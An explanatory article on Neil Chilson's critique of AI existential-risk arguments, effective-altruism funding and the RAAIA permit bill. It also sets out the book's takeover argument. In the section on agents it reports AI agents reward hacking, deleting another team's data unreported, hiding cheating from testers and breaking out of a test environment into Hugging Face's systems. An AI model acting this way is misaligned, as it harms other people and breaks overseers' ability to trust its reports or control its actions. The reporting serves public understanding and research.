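# Neil Chilson's criticism of the AI safety movement, its claims of existential risk and its funding

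## Neil Chilson and the movement he criticises

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who works on technology policy. He heads artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and was previously chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Since 2023 he has written against proposals to license or halt the development of advanced AI, and against the network of researchers, advocates and donors behind many of them, usually called the AI safety movement. Its members disagree about much, but they share the belief that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and that people should act before that happens.

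Chilson argues that the case for AI catastrophe rests on thought experiments and extrapolation, not on evidence. He says the laws that believers in it propose would give governments authoritarian powers. He also says that one philanthropic movement, effective altruism, has funded these believers and their lobbying with hundreds of millions of dollars.

He set out the second and third claims in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which the libertarian magazine Reason published in 2024. The same year, he publicly argued with the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, about its model bill to require permits for advanced AI. He states the first claim most fully in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his 2026 review in Reason of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

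### From the FTC to the Abundance Institute

Chilson holds two degrees in computer science, from Harding University and the University of Illinois, and a law degree from George Washington University. According to *About Neil*, the biography that accompanied his congressional testimony in 2025, he practised telecommunications law before joining the FTC in January 2014. There he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, who became the agency's acting chairman, and then became chief technologist. A profile by the International Center for Law & Economics, *Neil Chilson*, gives the title as acting chief technologist. He worked on the economics of privacy and convened a workshop on "informational injury", the harm people suffer when others misuse or expose data about them. It is hard to decide what counts as such an injury and how to show that it happened, and Chilson asks for similar proof in his later writing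 on AI.

After the FTC, he joined Stand Together, the philanthropic network that the industrialist Charles Koch founded. Stand Together's *Neil Chilson* says he led its technology policy and related grant-making, so he knows policy philanthropy from the donor's side. He was then a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University before moving to the Abundance Institute. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) described the institute's mission as creating the "cultural and policy environment necessary for emerging technologies to germinate, develop ...". He still held his post there in April 2026.

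Most of these employers favoured light regulation of technology well before legislators began to consider AI catastrophe. Chilson's position on AI therefore applies an older, more general view, which he had worked out in a book. This history is not an argument against his position.

### Order that nobody directs

The book is *Getting Out of Control: Emergent Leadership in a Complex World*. It is about what complexity science can teach leaders in public policy and private life, according to Reletter's *Getting Out of Control*, which summarises the newsletter of the same name. The central idea is emergent order, in which many people pursuing local aims can produce a pattern that serves some purpose without anyone designing or supervising the whole.

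Prices are the standard example. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained the mechanism in 1945 with the case of tin. If somebody finds a new use for the metal, or a mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin or switch to a substitute, and the higher price leads other mines to dig more. The economy adjusts even though hardly anyone in it knows what caused the shortage. In his review for Reason, Chilson similarly writes that markets predict scarcity through price signals and steer resources accordingly, though no individual fully understands or controls them. His other examples are farming, which people practised for millennia without biochemistry, and institutions, which grew out of slowly changing norms.

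Chilson concludes from such cases that not understanding a system completely is different from having no control over it. He adds that complex systems can correct themselves, as when a firm that misjudges its customers loses money and a rival takes its place. Some systems are also "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Anyone who tries to steer a whole society faces this limit, however clever they are. Chilson applies the point to a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks). The same reasoning counts against a government agency that must judge a general-purpose technology before people have found out what to do with it.

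The theory is a good reply to the inference "nobody fully understands this, therefore it is dangerous", but it is weaker as reassurance. Chilson writes that complex systems *can* generate robustness, but they can also generate bank runs and arms races, which nobody directs and in which every participant may be acting sensibly. Some of the people he opposes see the AI industry this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan in July 2026 that recommends a deal between the major powers "to avoid a dangerous race to superintelligence", as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Such a race is also an emergent process. The theory therefore does not show whether a particular undirected process will end well, and judging that requires evidence about the process itself.

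### Effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar. In the 2024 article, Chilson credits it with bringing pragmatism to philanthropy and says that many of its followers have done good works. But he objects to what he calls "a powerful faction of doomsayers" inside it, and to the doctrine that he thinks gave them their opportunity.

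That doctrine is longtermism, the view that effects on people who may live in the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In Chilson's account, they value each potential future life about as much as a living person's, so any extinction event, however unlikely, "imposes infinite costs".

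"Infinite" overstates it. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation (the reduction in probability multiplied by the number of lives at stake). Someone who also counts 800 billion people yet to be born adds another 80 million. The second figure is a hundred times the first, which is why longtermists rank the cause so high, but both are finite and the first is already large. A person who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can therefore worry about it for the sake of people alive today. Both figures depend on whether the programme really would lower the risk by one in ten thousand, so Chilson's complaint about evidence matters more than his complaint about longtermist philosophy.

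Alignment, the other term that needs care, is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Chilson describes it as the effort to ensure that advanced AI systems share human values. That is harder, because a company can check whether its coding assistant did what a customer asked, but there is no agreed list of human values to check against. He adds that, for Yudkowsky and Soares, alignment determines whether an indifferent machine destroys the world. His objections in the review concern their version of alignment, not the everyday engineering.

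Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and created LessWrong, a website at the centre of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason more accurately and have long taken an interest in AI. In 2024 Chilson called MIRI one of the most influential and longest-standing effective-altruist organisations. That label is loose, since the institute dates from 2000, about a decade before effective altruism had a name. His 2026 wording, that the rationalist subculture and effective altruism overlap, is more accurate. Chilson quotes MIRI's stated objective, which is to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) worldwide.

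His other opponents are policy groups. CAIP drafted the permit bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). The Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation with a similar name, sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

### From a worldwide halt to published safety plans

These groups want very different things. At one end, a team at MIRI has drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which would leave people access to current, safe applications. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a halt, with military force as the last resort against data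 centres that defy it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for a milder measure, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its October 2025 statement goes further. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The signatories include people well outside effective altruism. Chase Hardin's announcement for the institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. The AI Futures Project would let development continue, but under a slowdown that the United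 States and China could verify, so that superintelligence takes perhaps a decade to arrive instead of a year.

Other advocates leave international agreements aside and argue about what developers should owe the public under domestic law:

- **Liability.** A commentary on SB 1047 from LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the bill would have held developers liable only when they failed to take precautions listed in the statute. Since nobody yet knows which precautions are enough, its preferred incentive is to make developers bear the risk that their systems cause harm.
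- **Required mitigation.** SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, obliges large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), complains that it does not oblige them to reduce the risk.
- **Transparency first.** Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that laws drafted ahead of time were likely to create pointless compliance work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed SB 53 and similar state laws, in the hope that disclosure would produce the evidence for narrower rules later.

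Amodei, like Chilson, distrusts rules that legislators write before they know what they are regulating. They disagree about whether the benefits of compulsory disclosure outweigh its burdens in the meantime.

Chilson directs his strongest attacks at the first end of this range and at one far-reaching bill, RAAIA. He concedes in the review that few people publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals. But he says Yudkowsky's rhetoric has shaped the whole debate and makes people readier to concentrate power over AI in governments and established firms. In 2024 he had gone further and called both RAAIA and the milder SB 1047 products of one "radical E.A. faction". An objection to airstrikes on data centres does not apply to an incident-reporting rule just because the two share some supporters, so each proposal needs to be judged separately, as Chilson has done with some of them.

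### The risks he accepts, and whether he has moved

Chilson accepts that AI poses risks and that governments have a role in managing them. The review ends with a call for "thoughtful governance that addresses real risks", and he names cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. These harms can result from what people do with AI or from its ordinary use, even if AI has no aims of its own.

In 2023 he and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued against licensing powerful AI systems in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which the institute published. They opposed a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a product before it can be sold. They included transparency mandates, audits and wider liability for developers in the same "dangerous regulatory recipe".

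In late summer 2025, with SB 53 close to its final votes, Chilson judged the bill "less onerous and problematic" than SB 1047 because it required companies to explain their safety practices without dictating them. He made this assessment in *More on SB 53*, an issue of Getting Out of Control, the newsletter he writes with Thierer. He suggested changes, such as adding a sentence to make clear that a developer need not file a new report when someone else modifies its model. He also pointed out that the bill's heaviest duties applied only to companies with revenues above $500 million, although being trained by a smaller company does not make a model safer. "I personally think the risks are small", he wrote. He thought SB 53 would not reduce them much and that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size.

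In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) backs an alternative, a White House plan for a federal law that would override state rules aimed at AI developers. He stresses that it would preserve general tort law, under which people sue for injuries. An AI company could still be sued like any other company, but states could not create new duties that make it pay for what third parties do with its models.

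About a month later, the licensing question came up again, this time from a Republican administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering letting developers release advanced models only after proving them safe, as with FDA drugs. The newsletter's reply, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, repeats the 2023 position and bases it on the harm caused by delay. It argues that American patients waited three years longer than Europeans for the first beta blocker, and ten more for its approval to treat high blood pressure, and that nobody blames a regulator for the people who die waiting. But it supports voluntary testing, technical standards, information-sharing and a rapid response to concrete threats, and calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models.

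President Trump then signed an order close to that list. It sets up a voluntary scheme. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models have serious hacking abilities, and developers give the government access to those models up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) before other trusted partners. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*. Dean Ball, an analyst who had served in the Trump White House, called the order a mistake that lays the groundwork for licensing. Mowshowitz, who on balance welcomed it, thought it already amounted to compulsory licensing, since no leading developer could realistically refuse. Chilson, milder than either, approved of the order's explicit rejection of mandatory licensing, warned that missing deadlines would let officials "pick winners and losers", and concluded that it "may improve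 on the status quo".

Chilson has not changed his position on the two points that matter most. He opposed compulsory approval in both 2023 and 2026, and he gives no sign of taking extinction more seriously. But he will now tolerate more measures against the dangers he does accept, especially in cybersecurity, where he accepts government officials examining a model before its release if the developer has agreed to it.

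## Whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Chilson reviewed for Reason, is by Yudkowsky and Soares, who is MIRI's president. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Chilson says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that research will "inevitably" produce such machines. They do expect this if companies carry on, but they wrote the book to argue for a worldwide halt, which would be pointless if nothing could prevent the machines from being built.

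The argument runs through several chapters. Two reviews help to reconstruct it: Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and Kelsey Piper's, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (Kraus used to work for CAIP, the group whose bill Chilson attacked.) In outline:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and no law of physics forbids it, so they will succeed at some point unless somebody stops them.
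2. Nobody writes such a system's behaviour line by line. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do. In the authors' phrase, AI is "grown, not crafted".
3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals. The authors mean this in a thin sense, in which the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and sets traps.
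4. The goals will differ from the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet it produced people who crave ice cream.
5. Almost any such goal, if a superintelligence pursues it hard enough, kills people as a side effect. The system might use up the oxygen, overheat the planet or act to stop humans from building a rival.
6. Humans would lose the conflict, because the machine would think faster, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody expects.
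7. Developers get no second try. They can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and a method that works on those may fail on the first system that is strong enough.

The argument's conclusion becomes less likely with each uncertain premise it requires. A reader who gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a 48 percent chance. Chilson can therefore rebut the claim that extinction is nearly certain by weakening a few premises, but to show that the danger is negligible he needs to refute at least one.

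### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects in Reason that this merges understanding with acting. Under this definition, any sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, so the danger follows without any facts about machines. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, he writes, and Google Maps can predict commuting times without being able to drive or clear traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting.

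His examples show that prediction and steering are separable. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, agrees and distinguishes them by asking how one would grade each. If the chance of rain is 80 percent and forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to whatever then happens, a forecaster who says 80 percent averages −0.50 and one who says 99 percent averages −0.93, so the accurate forecast scores higher. Good predictors converge because their forecasts are checked against the same reality. Steering has no such common standard, because two equally skilled generals can aim at opposite outcomes. More data and computing power will tend to correct an AI system's mistakes of fact, but they will not correct its aims.

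So the definition alone does not make any machine dangerous. The book's argument also depends on a factual premise, that developers could not build a system that predicts at a superhuman level and does nothing else. Piper counts this among the premises that the book has "barely argued at all". Chilson has found a real gap here, although it is a missing argument and not a tautology.

The supplement argues that making hard predictions requires steering. Someone who wants to predict the physical world may have to design an experiment, start building the apparatus, realise that it needs stronger magnets and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. Chilson answers that this proves only that systems that cannot act will be unable to make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that cannot, but it still won't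 control the weather.

That is true of the weather, but saying so concedes the point in dispute, because a model running experiments would have to launch balloons, order instruments and revise its plans when something broke, all of which is action towards a goal. And if systems that act make better predictions, companies have a reason to build them. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review on a rationalist forum, is closer to Chilson's view. It argues from recent developments that AI could become much better at prediction without acquiring much more desire to do anything else. A cautious laboratory could try to build only that kind of system, but the industry is selling agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools.

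### Which part of an agent makes the plans

Chilson's second objection is that language models predict the next element in a sequence, do not optimise towards goals and cannot act in the world. Companies do turn them into agents, but he says the parts that set goals, plan and execute "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques". He argues that these parts are "crafted, not grown", so the book's warnings about growing alien minds do not apply to them.

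An agent consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, often called a harness. The harness sends the model instructions, passes its commands to a browser or terminal, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. Programmers write the harness and can read every line of it. Chilson would be right if the harness did the planning, but the model does that.

In current agents the model does most of the planning. It first learns to predict text, as Chilson says, and developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a person or an automatic check scores the result. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. After many thousands of tasks, the same weights, which people cannot read, hold both the ability to predict text and the ability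 to plan, use tools and recover from errors. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* dates the break with pure next-word prediction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Scott Alexander replies more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that human brains also predict what they will sense next, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot have plans.

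The tasks that agents now finish leave a lot of planning to the model. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from one programming language to another. The job covered about 535,000 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) credits much of the work to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and discloses that he works for Anthropic. The programmer Willison (2026) admired the project's human engineering, including its trial runs and adversarial review. Chilson's description fits that engineering. But people had not worked out beforehand how to translate half a million lines, and traditional planning software could not have done it for them.

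Tests for cheating are more telling because they show agents taking steps that no user or programmer asked for. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent scores well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

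Other findings from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

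Chilson's claim that people craft the planning parts of agents is therefore false. Training produces the component that chooses the steps, and its makers cannot read it. This removes his reason for exempting agents from the second and third premises of the book's argument.

The book's conclusion does not follow from this, because a system can be grown and still be controllable. Every model in Gray Swan's test was produced by training, and the worst cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. The agents were also cutting corners on tasks they had been assigned. These results don't show that they had goals beyond those tasks, let alone a plan to get rid of people.

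Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that good behaviour in a test tells us little about what a much more powerful system would do. In an August 2026 Anthropic study reported by InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which gives this argument some support. Training can make some behaviour completely reliable, since a chatbot asked for two plus two will answer four every time, but Piper finished the book unsure whether the same could be done for an AI's goals.

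### Markets made of people

Chilson also offers markets as a counterexample to the idea that a powerful system is dangerous if nobody understands it. He says markets fit the book's definition of intelligence, since they predict and steer, and that they have generated "unprecedented prosperity".

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of the supplement, also uses the stock market to show what it is like to face something smarter than any one person. Anyone who knows that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which raises the price until the bargain is gone. Hardly anyone can then predict tomorrow's price better than the market does. Both sides therefore accept that a market can outperform the people in it.

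But those people also supply its aims. A price rises because somebody wants a thing and can pay for it, and traders can refuse a bad deal. Suppose a family can afford $1,000 a year for a field to grow food on, and a company run by AI systems can afford $5,000 to cover it with solar panels for its computers. The company gets the field, and the price mechanism has worked as it should. If such companies could outbid people for most land and energy, it would keep working while people starved. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten predicts that as AIs become richer and humans poorer, the economy will gradually stop making goods for humans and make them for AIs instead.

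The market analogy supports a narrower claim than Chilson's, that a system nobody understands can serve people well as long as people provide its goals and hold the purchasing power. The history of markets cannot settle whether people would succeed in giving a superintelligence its goals, which is the alignment problem.

Chilson's other argument from markets holds up better. He argues that markets, societies and ecosystems would respond to what an AI did, so it would be one player among many. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point more concretely in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. A person who has to play chess against an AI can run a second copy of it, follow its advice and win about half the time. Lee expects rival companies to match any leading model within months, so a rogue AI would face humans advised by the second-best AI. Yudkowsky and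 Soares answer, as Kraus reports, that people would not know how to steer the advisers either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Lee's defence works only if enough of the other AIs do what their users want.

### What nobody can predict

Chilson's last objection is that complex systems defeat every planner, because many of them are computationally irreducible.

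A pattern of squares shows how people may have to run a system to find out what it will do. The first row has one black square with white squares on either side, and each row determines the one below it. A new square is black if exactly one of two things is true: the square above and to the left is black, or at least one of the other two above it (directly above, and above to the right) is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. You can find where the hour hand of a clock will be in a million hours without following it hour by hour, because you can divide a million by twelve and move the hand forward by the remainder. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who introduced the term computational irreducibility, conjectured that the rule for the squares allows no such shortcut. If he is right, you would have to work through the earlier rows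 to learn the colour of the middle square in the millionth row.

Chilson argues that if economies and societies are like this, a superintelligence that tried to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty as human planners, "just with more computational resources to waste on unsolvable problems".

The argument is incomplete because irreducibility limits foresight, and control often needs very little foresight if corrections come quickly. In the example of the squares, someone who could recolour one square in each new row could keep the middle square black forever without predicting anything. A reader in a debate on Understanding AI gave the physical example of the hot gas in a fusion reactor, which fast control systems hold in place even though it is chaotic.

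An AI would not need perfect predictions to outcompete people, who face the same limits. It would only have to do better than they do. Chilson says *If Anyone Builds It* assumes that greater intelligence brings "omnipotent control", but the book rejects the idea that a more advanced mind is omniscient. It says that even very advanced aliens could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The book's claim is about relative ability. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, and says that nobody can foresee the moves it will make against a human player but anybody can foresee who will win.

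Lee shares Chilson's view of complex systems and builds a more detailed argument on it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". Lee replies that living things are too complicated for that, so even a brilliant designer must run experiments, which are slow. He also considers chess a misleading comparison, because both players see the whole board and start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. He adds that the physicists and codebreakers of the Second World War were cleverer than Roosevelt and Churchill, who nevertheless stayed in charge.

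This is a good reason to expect that any struggle for control would take longer than the book suggests and give people more chances to notice it, but it doesn't guarantee that they would win. Another reader in the same Understanding AI debate suggested that by the time people noticed a problem, the economy might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do enormous damage.

### Other critics of the book

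Chilson's general complaint, that the case consists of thought experiments and extrapolation, is common. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds examples in the book that do not quite make sense and premises that its authors never fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) regard the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and also question its evidence.

Kraus disputes the book's claim that there will be no second try, which Chilson's review does not challenge. Kraus argues that developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. That would fail if there were a sharp break between the last system too weak to be dangerous and the first one able to kill everyone, but the book does not make clear why such a break would occur. Kraus also finds society too passive in the book's story of an AI takeover. The fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann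 hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations. In reality, by late 2026 SB 53 was in force and outside groups were routinely testing new models.

Several of these critics are much more worried than Chilson. Lee thinks it is complacent to dismiss superintelligence as too distant to matter. Kraus writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Piper doubts that the laboratories will manage to build a general superintelligence, but calls the attempt "ludicrously dangerous" and sees no reason why a democracy should allow it. They think the risk is worth acting on even if the authors are overconfident.

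### Infinite costs and ordinary probabilities

In a 2024 article in Reason, Chilson says people act on such a risk because of the "infinite costs" that longtermists attach to extinction. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal bliss makes it worth believing in God. If Chilson is right, people act because the imagined loss is so large, and the evidence for the risk hardly affects their decision.

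Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, concede in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots". They say it would have governments impose extreme costs on people alive today in return for minuscule reductions in risk, and they think democracies could not accept that.

But most people who work on AI risk do not think the chance is minuscule. While preparing an article for the magazine Asterisk, the blogger who writes Thing of Things asked AI safety workers how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. According to the post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, they gave figures such as 10, 20 and 50 percent, and sometimes 99. The blogger acknowledges that people who give high figures are also the most likely to take such jobs. The blogger's own guess is about 1 percent, which is still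 an ordinary probability, close to the share of people who have red hair.

Shulman and Thornley therefore leave future generations out of the calculation. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives within about a century and a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe if it does, or 10 percent overall. Adding 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents. At that level of risk, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a lot of spending. Lowering every American's risk of death by one in ten thousand would save about 34,000 lives in expectation. US agencies commonly value a life saved at $10 million or more, so the benefit would be worth at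 least $340 billion, without counting foreigners or future generations.

Chilson's claim about infinite costs is thus a fair criticism of one argument, but it describes the movement poorly. A stronger criticism would question where the 10 percent comes from. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative of the three, and mention that machine-learning researchers' answers to one survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also helps his case by arguing that a decision depends on the chance that the action makes a difference, not on the size of the risk. Someone who accepts a 10 percent risk of catastrophe still has to show that a particular law would reduce it.

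## Whether laws against AI catastrophe are authoritarian

CAIP published RAAIA in April 2024 as a model bill, a complete draft that it hoped a member of Congress would introduce. No member had introduced it when Chilson attacked it in Reason later that year. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, explained the bill's purpose in the Center for AI Policy's announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk, so the government had to monitor advanced AI and be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency.

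### What RAAIA would have required

The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would have appointed its administrator, subject to confirmation by the Senate. The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers, which Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary, describes roughly as follows:

| Tier | Systems in it | What the developer would have to do |
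|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those trained with 10²⁴ operations or more that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if the system scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or with abilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
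| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to decide within 30 months |

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. According to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. At the same price per operation, 10²⁴ operations would have cost a hundredth as much, which a small company could afford. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low.

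A high-concern system would have needed separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, hold its weights and deploy it. A substantial change would have required a new application. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would have scored each application within 60 days, considering the developer's security, its ability to predict what the model could do, and its reputation. A rejected applicant could have appealed to a board and then to the courts.

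The agency would also have tracked high-performance AI chips. Chilson says in Reason that anyone who bought, sold or even gave away one covered chip without the right form would have committed a crime. Training a model after the agency refused a permit, or lying on an application, would have been a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. Developers would have been liable for harm even if they could not have foreseen that their system would be misaligned.

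Finally, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights and halt all frontier AI work. Chilson called these powers "dictatorial" and quoted a provision for guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons" from buildings.

### The checks from Congress and the courts

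Chilson first responded in a post on X in April 2024. He called RAAIA "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career, and a jobs programme for doomers "who want to regulate math". He also posted six paragraphs from the bill that he said were meant to get around any check from Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz disliked the slogans but credited Chilson for citing the text, and responded clause by clause.

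Chilson was right about RAAIA's clause on the Congressional Review Act. Under that act, Congress can strike down a new federal rule, and the agency may not then issue another that is "substantially the same". RAAIA would have treated a rule as different if the agency changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could have reissued it with a $1.2 million fine, and Congress would have had to start again. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

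He defended most of the rest. One paragraph of the bill let the administrator skip the usual 60-day wait before a rule takes effect if the delay would leave a major security risk in place. Chilson later wrote in Reason that the bill tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act. That is an overstatement, because the paragraph explicitly preserved Congress's power to disapprove the rule afterwards. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great importance, so another paragraph declared that Congress intended to give the agency that authority. Mowshowitz found the wording uncomfortable but thought Congress too slow to settle such details itself. A statute that openly grants broad power may be unwise, but it does not bypass Congress, because Congress would have to pass it.

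The paragraph on judicial review is harder to defend. If the agency made a standard stricter, a court could set the change aside only if the agency had exceeded its authority or if "clear and convincing evidence" showed that setting it aside would pose no major security risk. A developer would have had to prove that the stricter standard was unnecessary, even though good evidence on the subject is scarce. Mowshowitz was "not loving it" but considered the remaining review reasonable. Chilson's description of the bill as a one-way ratchet is fair here. Mowshowitz noticed a similar bias elsewhere in the bill, which required the agency to correct thresholds every year if they were too lax, but not if they had become needlessly strict.

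Mowshowitz also shared Chilson's worry about official discretion. If an applicant's reputation counted towards its score, he wrote, officials could deny a permit to Elon Musk or shut out newcomers. He accepted some discretion because he expected companies to find ways around any fixed set of technical rules. Overall, he thought RAAIA was a serious and thoughtful draft that went too far in places.

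### Weather models, open source and the six-month shutdown

After Chilson repeated his case in Reason, CAIP's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, calling the article "deeply misleading" and disputing three of its statements.

Chilson had written that the agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. According to Mowshowitz, the bill let their developers apply through a fast-track form of less than two pages, with no application fee, as it did for self-driving cars, fraud detection and several other specialised uses. Green-Lowe was wrong, because having to apply is not an exemption. But Chilson did not mention the short form, and a reader of his article would assume that weather forecasters faced the full permit process. Many forecasters would not have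 needed the form at all, because systems below 10²⁴ operations started in the lowest tier.

The second dispute concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Chilson said their developers would have to verify and track every user and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but this does not answer the point about tracking. The bill's scoring criteria included knowing customers' real identities, tracing how people used the model and being able to shut it down. A developer who has published a model's weights can do none of this for copies that other people hold.

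The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of open development and not to refuse such projects automatically. Mowshowitz nevertheless calculated that an open model in the high-concern tier would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment. He concluded that it could not sensibly get a permit, and he approved of that result. Chilson was wrong to suggest that the burden fell on all open-source projects, since those in the lowest tier had no duties, but his account was more accurate than Green-Lowe's for the most capable open models.

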